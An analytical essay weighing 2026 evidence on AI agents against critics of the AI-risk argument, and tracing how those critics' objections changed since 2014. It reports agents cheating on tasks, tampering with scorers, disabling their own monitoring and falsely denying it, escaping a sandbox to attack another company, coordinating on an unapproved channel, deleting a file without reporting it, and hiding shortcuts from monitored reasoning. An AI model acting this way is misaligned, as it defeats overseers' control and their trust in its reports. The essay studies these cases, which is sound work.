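In 2022 Grace thought demand might stay mainly with systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which answer requests without pursuing goals. AI companies now hand whole tasks to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without any help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, so there is clearly demand for agents.

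Proponents expected this. Commercial value was the first reason on Grace's list for thinking AI would be goal-directed. The figures support the claim only in Jenner and Treutlein's weak sense of reliably achieving an objective, and only for some tasks. They don't show that an agent would seize every opportunity to do better, as a utility maximiser would. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise since March may be due to researchers learning what agents are good at.

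*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of the tasks agents could finish half the time, measured by how long they take human professionals, had doubled about every seven months for six years. Even a tenfold error in the measured lengths would shift a forecast based on this trend by only about 23 months, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. On MIRI's view that solving long problems amounts to pursuing a goal, the trend is direct evidence for its premise. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that people have to put back on course is closer to Grace's weak pseudo-agent than to a maximiser, although it may have needed help only because it lacked skill.

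Whether agents break rules to reach an objective is a better test of the stronger kind of goal-directedness. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often they do in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

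The best and worst scores differ by a factor of almost 80, although the companies train their models in broadly similar ways. This makes it harder to argue that current training inevitably produces rule-breakers. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Garfinkel would expect if developers notice and correct faults. But a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would still average only 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%, which has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Proponents can also argue that a capable schemer would behave well in such a test. Low scores should still count somewhat against the worry, especially for models that are not good enough at deception to hide what they do.

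The rate also depends on how the tester words the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its "ability to play chess" while it had access to a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the program in its final answers. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own reasoning. Astra did not use the program in any of the next five games, and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still play five clean games in a row about once in twenty tries. Even so, an agent that cared only about winning would have ignored the definition. Astra's silence about the program is harder to interpret, because an agent that thought the program was allowed had no particular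 reason to mention it.

Unclear wording doesn't explain every case. According to The Decoder, every leading model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat. AISI never prompted a model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a test or broke an explicit rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI it used to search the records may have missed some cases. But hacking exercises reward finding ways around barriers, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models break rules in an office.

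In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard on harmless tasks, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harsher view of OpenAI's agent incidents on his blog, thezvi. He thinks an agent that gets around its restrictions to finish a task shows an early form of instrumental convergence.

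The two readings are closer than they look, because instrumental convergence requires only a goal and an obstacle, not a malicious final goal. The important question is whether the agents misread their instructions, as Astra may have done at chess, or knew that the monitoring was in the way. The false denial suggests the latter, but the agent may simply have been mistaken about what it had done.

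An incident in July fits instrumental convergence better. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved channel, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Grace had imagined AI systems pursuing commercial aims "within broad legality" and rarely doing anything shocking, which does not describe these agents. Carlsmith had suggested denying AI systems any private way to communicate as a safeguard, but the agents found a way around that too. However, they were trying to get a good score on one test, and nothing about the episode suggests that they wanted to keep what they had gained. That is what one would expect from Grace's objection about short-term goals.

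Agents may also cheat because others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments (the plans were published before the data were collected) with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

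A maximiser has no reason to copy a method it has just seen fail, so Vaid's result looks more like imitation. It fits Belrose and Pope's view, that an AI learns many context-dependent habits, better than the idea that an AI has a single hidden goal. But it isn't reassuring about whether many AI systems would restrain one another, which Grace's critics and defenders had argued about. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, one agent's cheating made its neighbours more likely to cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

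### Whether training gives an AI the intended goals

For her second claim, Grace describes a scenario in which people try to train AI systems to care about what particular humans care about, and the systems usually do, as far as anyone can tell. Anthropic's researchers have partly confirmed this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories of AI systems behaving well.

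Training the models on cases like those in the test raised their test scores but did not improve their behaviour in separate audits. Proponents would have predicted this, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on outward behaviour doesn't control the drives a system acquires. The success of the advice training is harder for them to explain, because that was also training on outputs. Pope's account explains that success better, since a model that already has a concept of good behaviour can connect a lesson about advice to its own conduct.

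Pope's account does not predict how often such connections will form. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that generalises poorly need not have bad goals. If it is considerate in one setting and careless in another, it may have no overall goal, which would support Grace's doubts about the first claim and weaken her hopes about the second.

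Bad behaviour can also spread from one context to another. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. In Vaid's experiments, agents were given a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Neither result shows that bad habits generally spread further than good ones, since the researchers measured different kinds of training and exposure.

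The most uncomfortable result for optimists comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

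Proponents had described this mechanism in advance, most closely in Christiano's example of an AI that learns to hide its tampering. Critics who rely on developers catching faults early have to explain how developers will do so if correcting a fault can hide it. However, the result doesn't show a model with a secret long-term goal. Google's penalty applied to words, and a model can learn to leave words out without planning to deceive. In separate tests designed to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring, it did not, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

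OpenAI made a similar mistake, accidentally grading the written reasoning of some of its models, but saw no clear loss in how well people could monitor that reasoning. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expected the reasoning to become less informative under enough pressure. The two reports are compatible if the effect depends on how much pressure training puts on the reasoning and what it rewards. Nobody yet knows how much pressure would be too much for a much more capable model, or whether such a model would need to write down its reasoning at all.

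Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tried a way round the problem. They agree that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Their method works in three steps:

1. A monitor flags cheating during training.
2. The changes that training would make in response go only into a separate set of parameters.
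3. After training, the developers delete those parameters.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this could prevent even cheating that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the intended task. Both sides of the argument about evolution can use this result. Hu and colleagues used the control over a network's numbers that Pope had said evolution lacked, but they needed it because the ordinary method, rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad, was unreliable. Their models were small and their monitors simple, so the experiments don't show that the method would work on a model that recognised the monitor and planned around it.

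### Whether capability turns into power

Grace's third claim and Narayanan and Kapoor's chain both depend on how quickly AI gains influence. AI companies are the first place to look for evidence, because few outside rules slow them down. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is roughly right, Grace's scenario, in which AI takes several decades to grow from a minuscule fraction of cognitive work to most of it, looks too slow.

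The AI Futures Project expected this kind of adoption, with AI companies far ahead of hospitals and courts. The share fits Narayanan and Kapoor's framework less well, although Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between the tasks. The share does not show which of them is right. It can double only about twice more before reaching 100%, so one cannot simply extend the trend, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

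By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's own AI progress, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company credited an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. This is the familiar kind of feedback that Grace had pictured. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The company and Kavukcuoglu may have been describing different periods or using "self-improvement" differently. Narayanan had already criticised the term as too broad.

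AI can also do more work without producing more research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much running time for its agents produced 3.1 times as much scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. Evidence that AI has sped up research would support the people who expect a fast loop. If AI has not yet done so, that would support their critics less strongly, because the loop could start slowly and speed up only when AI no longer needs people for the remaining steps.

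AI adoption outside AI companies has fit the normal technology view well. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. People are trying AI much faster than their organisations are changing, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted from the history of electric factories. But the AI Futures Project's scenario does not depend on most offices changing first, so these surveys provide little evidence for choosing between the two views about danger.

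Success at software or research tasks doesn't show that an AI would beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about those two skills need a different kind of evidence. Grace makes a similar prediction in her objection about headroom, the room for improvement above human level. She imagined that much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance, and that complicated schemes would fail because the world is too uncertain to plan for. If AI fails to beat trained people at these skills, that would rule out one route to power but leave others open. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, targeted computers and did not depend on outdoing people at forecasting or persuasion.

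The evidence on control is more mixed. Fortune reported that OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This fits Grace's picture of people keeping the jobs that need trust. But agents that could weaken the company's monitoring had more access than their tasks required, contrary to the rule of least privilege that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to adopt such controls out of self-interest, and after the incidents OpenAI began making it harder for models to disable monitoring. A critic can say the company learned from a survivable mistake, while a proponent can answer that it strengthened the control only after it had failed.

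Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's controls uses AI systems to supervise other AI systems. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Other agents had already seen the method by then. A company could hide rejected work from other agents, which would be easy in an experiment but harder where agents share code and messages all day. The finding shows a weakness in one way of organising supervision, but not that supervision has to fail.

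Most of the problems that people have reported with AI agents are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4%, or 121 reports, severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because people seldom post about tasks that went well. The reports do resemble the picture behind Grace's comparison with corporations, in which powerful systems cause trouble that people can contain. Grace also pictured a world in which nobody ever saw an AI make itself more coherent. The classifier labelled 24 reports as self-modification, but an agent can change its own settings or code without making its preferences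 more consistent.

All of these reports concern failures that somebody noticed, in systems too weak to stop people from fixing them. The Decoder reports that AISI warns cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because better models could find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. The number of tasks also matters. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate carried over to real work, a company that gave it 100,000 tasks would have about 800 cheats to find.

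## How the weak point critics name changed from 2014 to 2026

When Bostrom published his book in 2014, its best-known critics mostly replied that superhuman AI was very far off. Narayanan and Kapoor, among the best-known critics now, accept that AI will keep getting more capable but dispute what would follow. The change could mean that proponents have repaired a faulty argument, or that critics have lost one objection after another. It may also partly reflect who the critics were at each time.

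### Too far away, or too vague

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told people to relax. He argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that both would probably take centuries. He noted that deep learning could sort pictures of cats without any idea of what a cat is, and that a Roomba does not know that humans exist. With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Twelve years later, chatbots can discuss both cats and human motives in detail, so his prediction about understanding now looks wrong. Whether AI has intentions is still in dispute.

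Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted version of the objection in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. That December he used a planet around Alpha Centauri instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), and he was still using the Mars comparison in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Ng did not deny any premise of the argument and allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw nothing useful to do about it yet and worried more about lost jobs.

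Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support this objection with data. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes how he had the main American AI association ask 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition. Of the 80 who replied, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 said never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

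Stuart Russell was one of the 80 respondents and had answered "more than 25 years", although he was worried about the risk. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had written that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book". Russell and Dafoe were right that a late date does not refute an argument that gives no date. But a late date does make the problem less urgent, and Etzioni claimed little more than that. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years.

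Other critics thought the idea was confused and not just premature. In October 2016 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk with the same title as Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. He restated Bostrom's argument in six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. They arise from ordinary physics.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at a computer's speed.
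6. It would want to improve itself again and again.

Ceglowski's six numbered premises do not include the claim that the AI's goals would conflict with ours. He added that claim afterwards, as something that happens by default, and then said he didn't "buy this argument at all". He thought complex minds would probably have complex motives, so a paperclip maximiser would be likelier to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. His numbered list therefore leaves out one of the steps he found least believable. He also doubted that intelligence always brings power, giving the example that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier.

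François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible. One of his reasons was the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered with coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row nobody can predict the next flip better than chance. But if each coin has a fixed, unknown bias, a simple rule works well. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. The rule works for coins of any bias, so it is more general than one that always gives 73%, and a person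 who also notices repeating patterns is more general still. The theorem shows only that none of this would help in a world without patterns.

This reply deals with the theorem but not with Chollet's better reason. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation, and that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky pointed out that the program AlphaGo Zero had surpassed everything people knew about Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and quick results, so the example shows little about learning in fields where each experiment takes months. Grace, and then Narayanan and Kapoor, later made similar points to Chollet's about where human power comes from.

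### From the jump to the AI's goals

In objections he presented between 2018 and 2020, Garfinkel accepted that superhuman AI might come but questioned whether it would come all at once. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, questioned a later step in the argument, from intelligence to power. They distinguished intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems by using things like tools. Human intelligence has not changed much over time, which suggests that people owe much of their present power to techne. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument seven years later.

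The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, thought that the fault was in the logic. They reduced the argument to two premises:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the ability to do everything the human mind can do and more. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end.

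Müller and Cannon argue that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout makes one of the premises doubtful. If intelligence is general, a superintelligent AI should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, which undermines premise 2. If intelligence is only instrumental, premise 1 is doubtful. A chess program is already superhuman at its task but has no information about anything beyond the board, and they ask how such a system would ever act outside the game and threaten humanity.

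A few months later the mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants paperclips can ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, and so would nearly always keep its old goal. It would switch only in odd cases, such as when a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did. Greater intelligence also wouldn't make it believe that killing people is bad in itself, unless that is a fact independent of anyone's goals. Häggström admitted that moral realism, the view that there are such facts, leaves some questions open.

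His reply assumes an AI with one fixed final goal, an assumption Grace questioned a year later. Müller and Cannon's point about reflection is stronger against an AI with muddled goals. Even then, it holds only if reflection makes the AI kinder, and people who think hard about their goals sometimes adopt worse ones. Müller and Cannon also note that the orthogonality thesis is much stronger than denying that cleverer beings are automatically more ethical. That denial seems to be enough for their modest conclusion that superintelligent AI poses a risk, so a proponent can give up the stronger thesis without losing much.

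The denial cannot support a high probability of catastrophe. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that proponents defend a claim about what is possible in theory and then use it to make hostile AI seem likely. Over the next few years, critics focused on this step from possible to likely. In 2022, Grace and then Barak and Edelman doubted that useful AI would have dangerous goals. Belrose and Pope attacked the reasons for expecting training to produce such goals.

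### Power, institutions and the messengers

In March 2025, a month before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, described large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They argued against thinking of the models mainly as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), a political scientist and a statistician who both worked on that paper, developed the idea further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they compare language models to markets and bureaucracies. Each of these reduces a complicated world to summaries that people can act on, such as prices, census categories or, with language models, patterns in a vast body of text. People have often treated markets and nations as beings with purposes, and Farrell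 and Shalizi think the same mistake is behind the belief that large models are "self-motivated agents in the making".

They doubt that such models will turn into all-powerful planners, for two reasons. The first is that developers use optimisers to train a model, but the trained model is not itself an optimiser. They cite research suggesting that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. The second is that governments have to weigh goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the American public works agency had to choose between reviving the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and calculation could not settle the choice because there was no best answer.

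The first reason resembles Grace's doubt about utility maximisers, and Jenner and Treutlein's answer to her applies here too. They argue that an AI that reliably achieves hard objectives can be dangerous however it works inside. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to raise a test score had a goal, even if only until the test ended. The second reason is a convincing reply to Farrell and Shalizi's main target, people who hope that AI will replace the civil service. But an AI that wanted power could take it without being able to govern well.

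Proponents could even use one of Farrell and Shalizi's examples. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few crude grades, and the owners of grain elevators profited by mixing just enough good grain into worse grain to earn a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people whom AI harms to have the same difficulty, which is a problem for critics who count on people to notice harm and correct it.

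The public debate in the autumn of 2026 was less about the argument's premises. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, it began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development. Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected the idea of extinction by 2030, and said that such fantasies had made AI's real harms worse.

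The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, criticized the people giving the warnings. He argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he called extinction a story that the industry has imposed. A poor record is a good reason to distrust insiders' figures, but not to replace them with zero. The industry also didn't invent the story. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good worried in 1965 about whether an "ultraintelligent machine" would be docile.

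Some critics answered the year's incidents directly. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan discussed what the incidents did and did not show. LeCun said that he had "zero concerns" about extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run them, but leaks explain only how the agents got out, not why they tried to.

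Less than two weeks later, at a press event in Seoul, LeCun made a broader argument. Park Ji-eun (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He added that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and rule people.

### The texts side by side

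The table lists 18 dated texts or groups of texts in which critics make clear which step of the argument they doubt. Most drew replies from proponents or are still widely quoted, so the sample is not random, and a different selection might show a different pattern. Franzen, Marcus and Ball are missing because they mainly disputed the date, the priorities or the people making the argument.

| Date | Critic | Step the critic doubts | Kind |
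|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Brooks | AI with intentions will come within a few centuries | Arrival |
| 2015 | Pinker | Intelligence brings a wish to dominate | Goals |
| 2015 | Ng | Dangerous AI is close enough to work on | Arrival |
| 2016 | Etzioni | Superintelligence is close enough to be a threat | Arrival |
| 2016 | Ceglowski | Several, including that a complex mind would have a simple goal | Goals |
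| 2017 | Chollet | Intelligence is general and can improve itself explosively | Arrival |
| 2018 | Jebari and Lundborg | Intelligence by itself brings power | Power |
| 2018–2020 | Garfinkel | One system will suddenly leap ahead | Jump |
| 2019 | LeCun and Zador | AI would want to take over | Goals |
| 2021 | Müller and Cannon | A generally intelligent AI could keep any goal | Goals |
| 2022 | Grace | Several, above all that AI's values will be too far from ours | Goals |
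| 2022 | Barak and Edelman | Developers will give AI long-term goals | Goals |
| 2023–2024 | Belrose and Pope | Training will produce bad goals | Goals |
| 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Capable AI will gain power that people cannot control | Power |
| 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | AI that behaves well has alien drives underneath | Goals |
| 2026 | Thorstad | Almost any goal leads an AI to seek great power | Goals |
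| 2026 | Farrell and Shalizi | Large models are becoming agents and all-powerful planners | Goals and power |
| 2026 | LeCun | Superhuman AI is near and will appear suddenly | Arrival and jump |

The objection that superhuman AI is too far away nearly disappeared. Four of the six texts up to 2017 doubt its arrival, but only one of the twelve later texts does. Critics raised doubts about goals from 2015 to 2026, so they did not move together from one premise to the next. The objections about goals became more exact, from Pinker's remark that being clever is not the same as wanting something to Belrose and Pope's calculations about a network that learned to add.

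### Why the objections changed

If critics were following the proponents, their objections should have changed when the argument did. They sometimes did, as when Belrose and Pope attacked Carlsmith's counting argument within months of his report. But Garfinkel criticised the assumption of a sudden jump while some proponents were already abandoning it. Changes in the argument also can't explain why critics stopped objecting that AI was "too far away", because Bostrom's argument had never depended on a date.

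Progress in AI explains that disappearance much better. Ng pointed out in 2015 that translation programs were trained on more text than any person could read and still translated far worse, and Etzioni told Inverse that AI programs routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. Neither example would work today. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists events that Etzioni later suggested should worry people: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited conversation tests such as Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Language models can now solve such schemas, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. His list was a better objection than his survey because later events can provide evidence against it.

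But better AI cannot explain why critics turned to jumps, goals and power, because at least seven of the texts in the table did so before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

More of the change came from new people joining the debate. Brooks, Ng and Etzioni led companies or laboratories that built AI, and they asked how far their own systems were from being dangerous. Garfinkel and Grace worked for organisations that took the danger seriously, so they knew the arguments well enough to look for gaps in them. Narayanan and Kapoor study how technology affects society, and Farrell studies political institutions, so they asked about power.

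Individual critics mostly kept the objection they started with. Farrell (2016), in *Frankenstein’s Children*, praised Ceglowski's talk for its treatment of "silly claims by philosophers about AI" and how those claims feed Silicon Valley's mythology. Ten years later, his essay with Shalizi opens by tracing the debate to science fiction of the 1990s. In 2017 Chollet held that a mind can do little apart from the system around it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes him expressing a similar view, that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

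People who change sides may be a better guide to which premise matters most. One blogger stopped worrying about existential risk from AI, then answered hundreds of replies in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. He believes that an agent needs a standing reward signal, persistent memory and some way of acting on the world, and that language models will not become agents. He also agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that any being able to create explanations can be persuaded by reason. Readers objected that this is no comfort if the being is a ruthless dictator who thinks very fast, and he had no firm answer. He ended up wondering whether he was still a "doomer" with longer timelines.

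If he was, his change of mind rested largely on the oldest objection in the table. Hinton changed his mind in the opposite direction over the same question. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Two people are weak evidence, but their cases suggest that beliefs about when such AI will arrive still determine who worries, even though critics now seldom write about it.

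### Critics who have not moved

LeCun's remarks in Seoul combine objections from several periods. His point that progress is gradual counts against Bostrom's version of the argument, but not against Christiano's or Karnofsky's, which don't depend on a sudden jump. He also said that developers can tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, much as he had told Russell in 2019 that they would build in safeguards. He claimed that AI only reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception is large because these are two of the skills an AI would need to improve AI.

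Robin Hanson's objection predates everything in the table. He argued against the sudden jump in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, ten years before Garfinkel's talk. Newer lists of objections also use his ideas. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania cites Hanson's notion of "betterness" to support the view that people misunderstand what intelligence is.

Hanania's essay may show why old objections survive. He lists eight reasons the worriers could be wrong, including that research will stagnate (35%) and that alignment will be easy (30%), with probabilities he says he made up. Any one of these reasons would be enough to defeat the worry, and he calculates a 12% chance that all eight are wrong. A critic who reasons like this never has to withdraw an objection, because even a weak one lowers that chance.

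Hanania admits that some of his reasons overlap. If one keeps only the more likely reason from each of the two pairs he mentions, the chance that every reason fails rises from 12% to about 22%. A commenter added that one could use the same method to prove that humanity is doomed, by listing enough ways AI could kill everyone.

### Repairs, replies and the next objection

One way to tell a repair from a reply is to ask whether proponents had already published the answer when the critic objected. They had in the dispute about when superintelligence would arrive, so Dafoe and Russell only needed to quote Bostrom. Häggström also answered Müller and Cannon with existing work, from 2008 and 2012, on why an agent would protect its goals. The objection to a sudden jump in capability required a repair, because Bostrom's argument relied on one system gaining an early lead, and proponents had to build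 versions that didn't. Counting arguments fall in between, because Carlsmith had already rejected the strict version, but Belrose and Pope weakened the hazy one. Neither side has a decisive answer on power and control.

If proponents are mainly repairing the argument, critics will next attack recursive self-improvement, which now plays much of the role that the jump played in Bostrom's argument. They would repeat old objections to the jump, with new data about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives self-improving AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2028, so critics will soon have a forecast to check.

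If proponents are instead answering the objections one by one, critics should openly concede the early premises and concentrate on the last ones, about whether people can control AI more capable than themselves and whether they could recover after losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor's acceptance of growing AI capability fits this prediction, but LeCun's remarks in Seoul do not.

The table better supports a third expectation, that the next objection will depend on who joins the debate next. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 took place on computer networks, so security engineers are likely to join. They are used to asking whether a system stays contained when something inside it misbehaves, whatever the reason.
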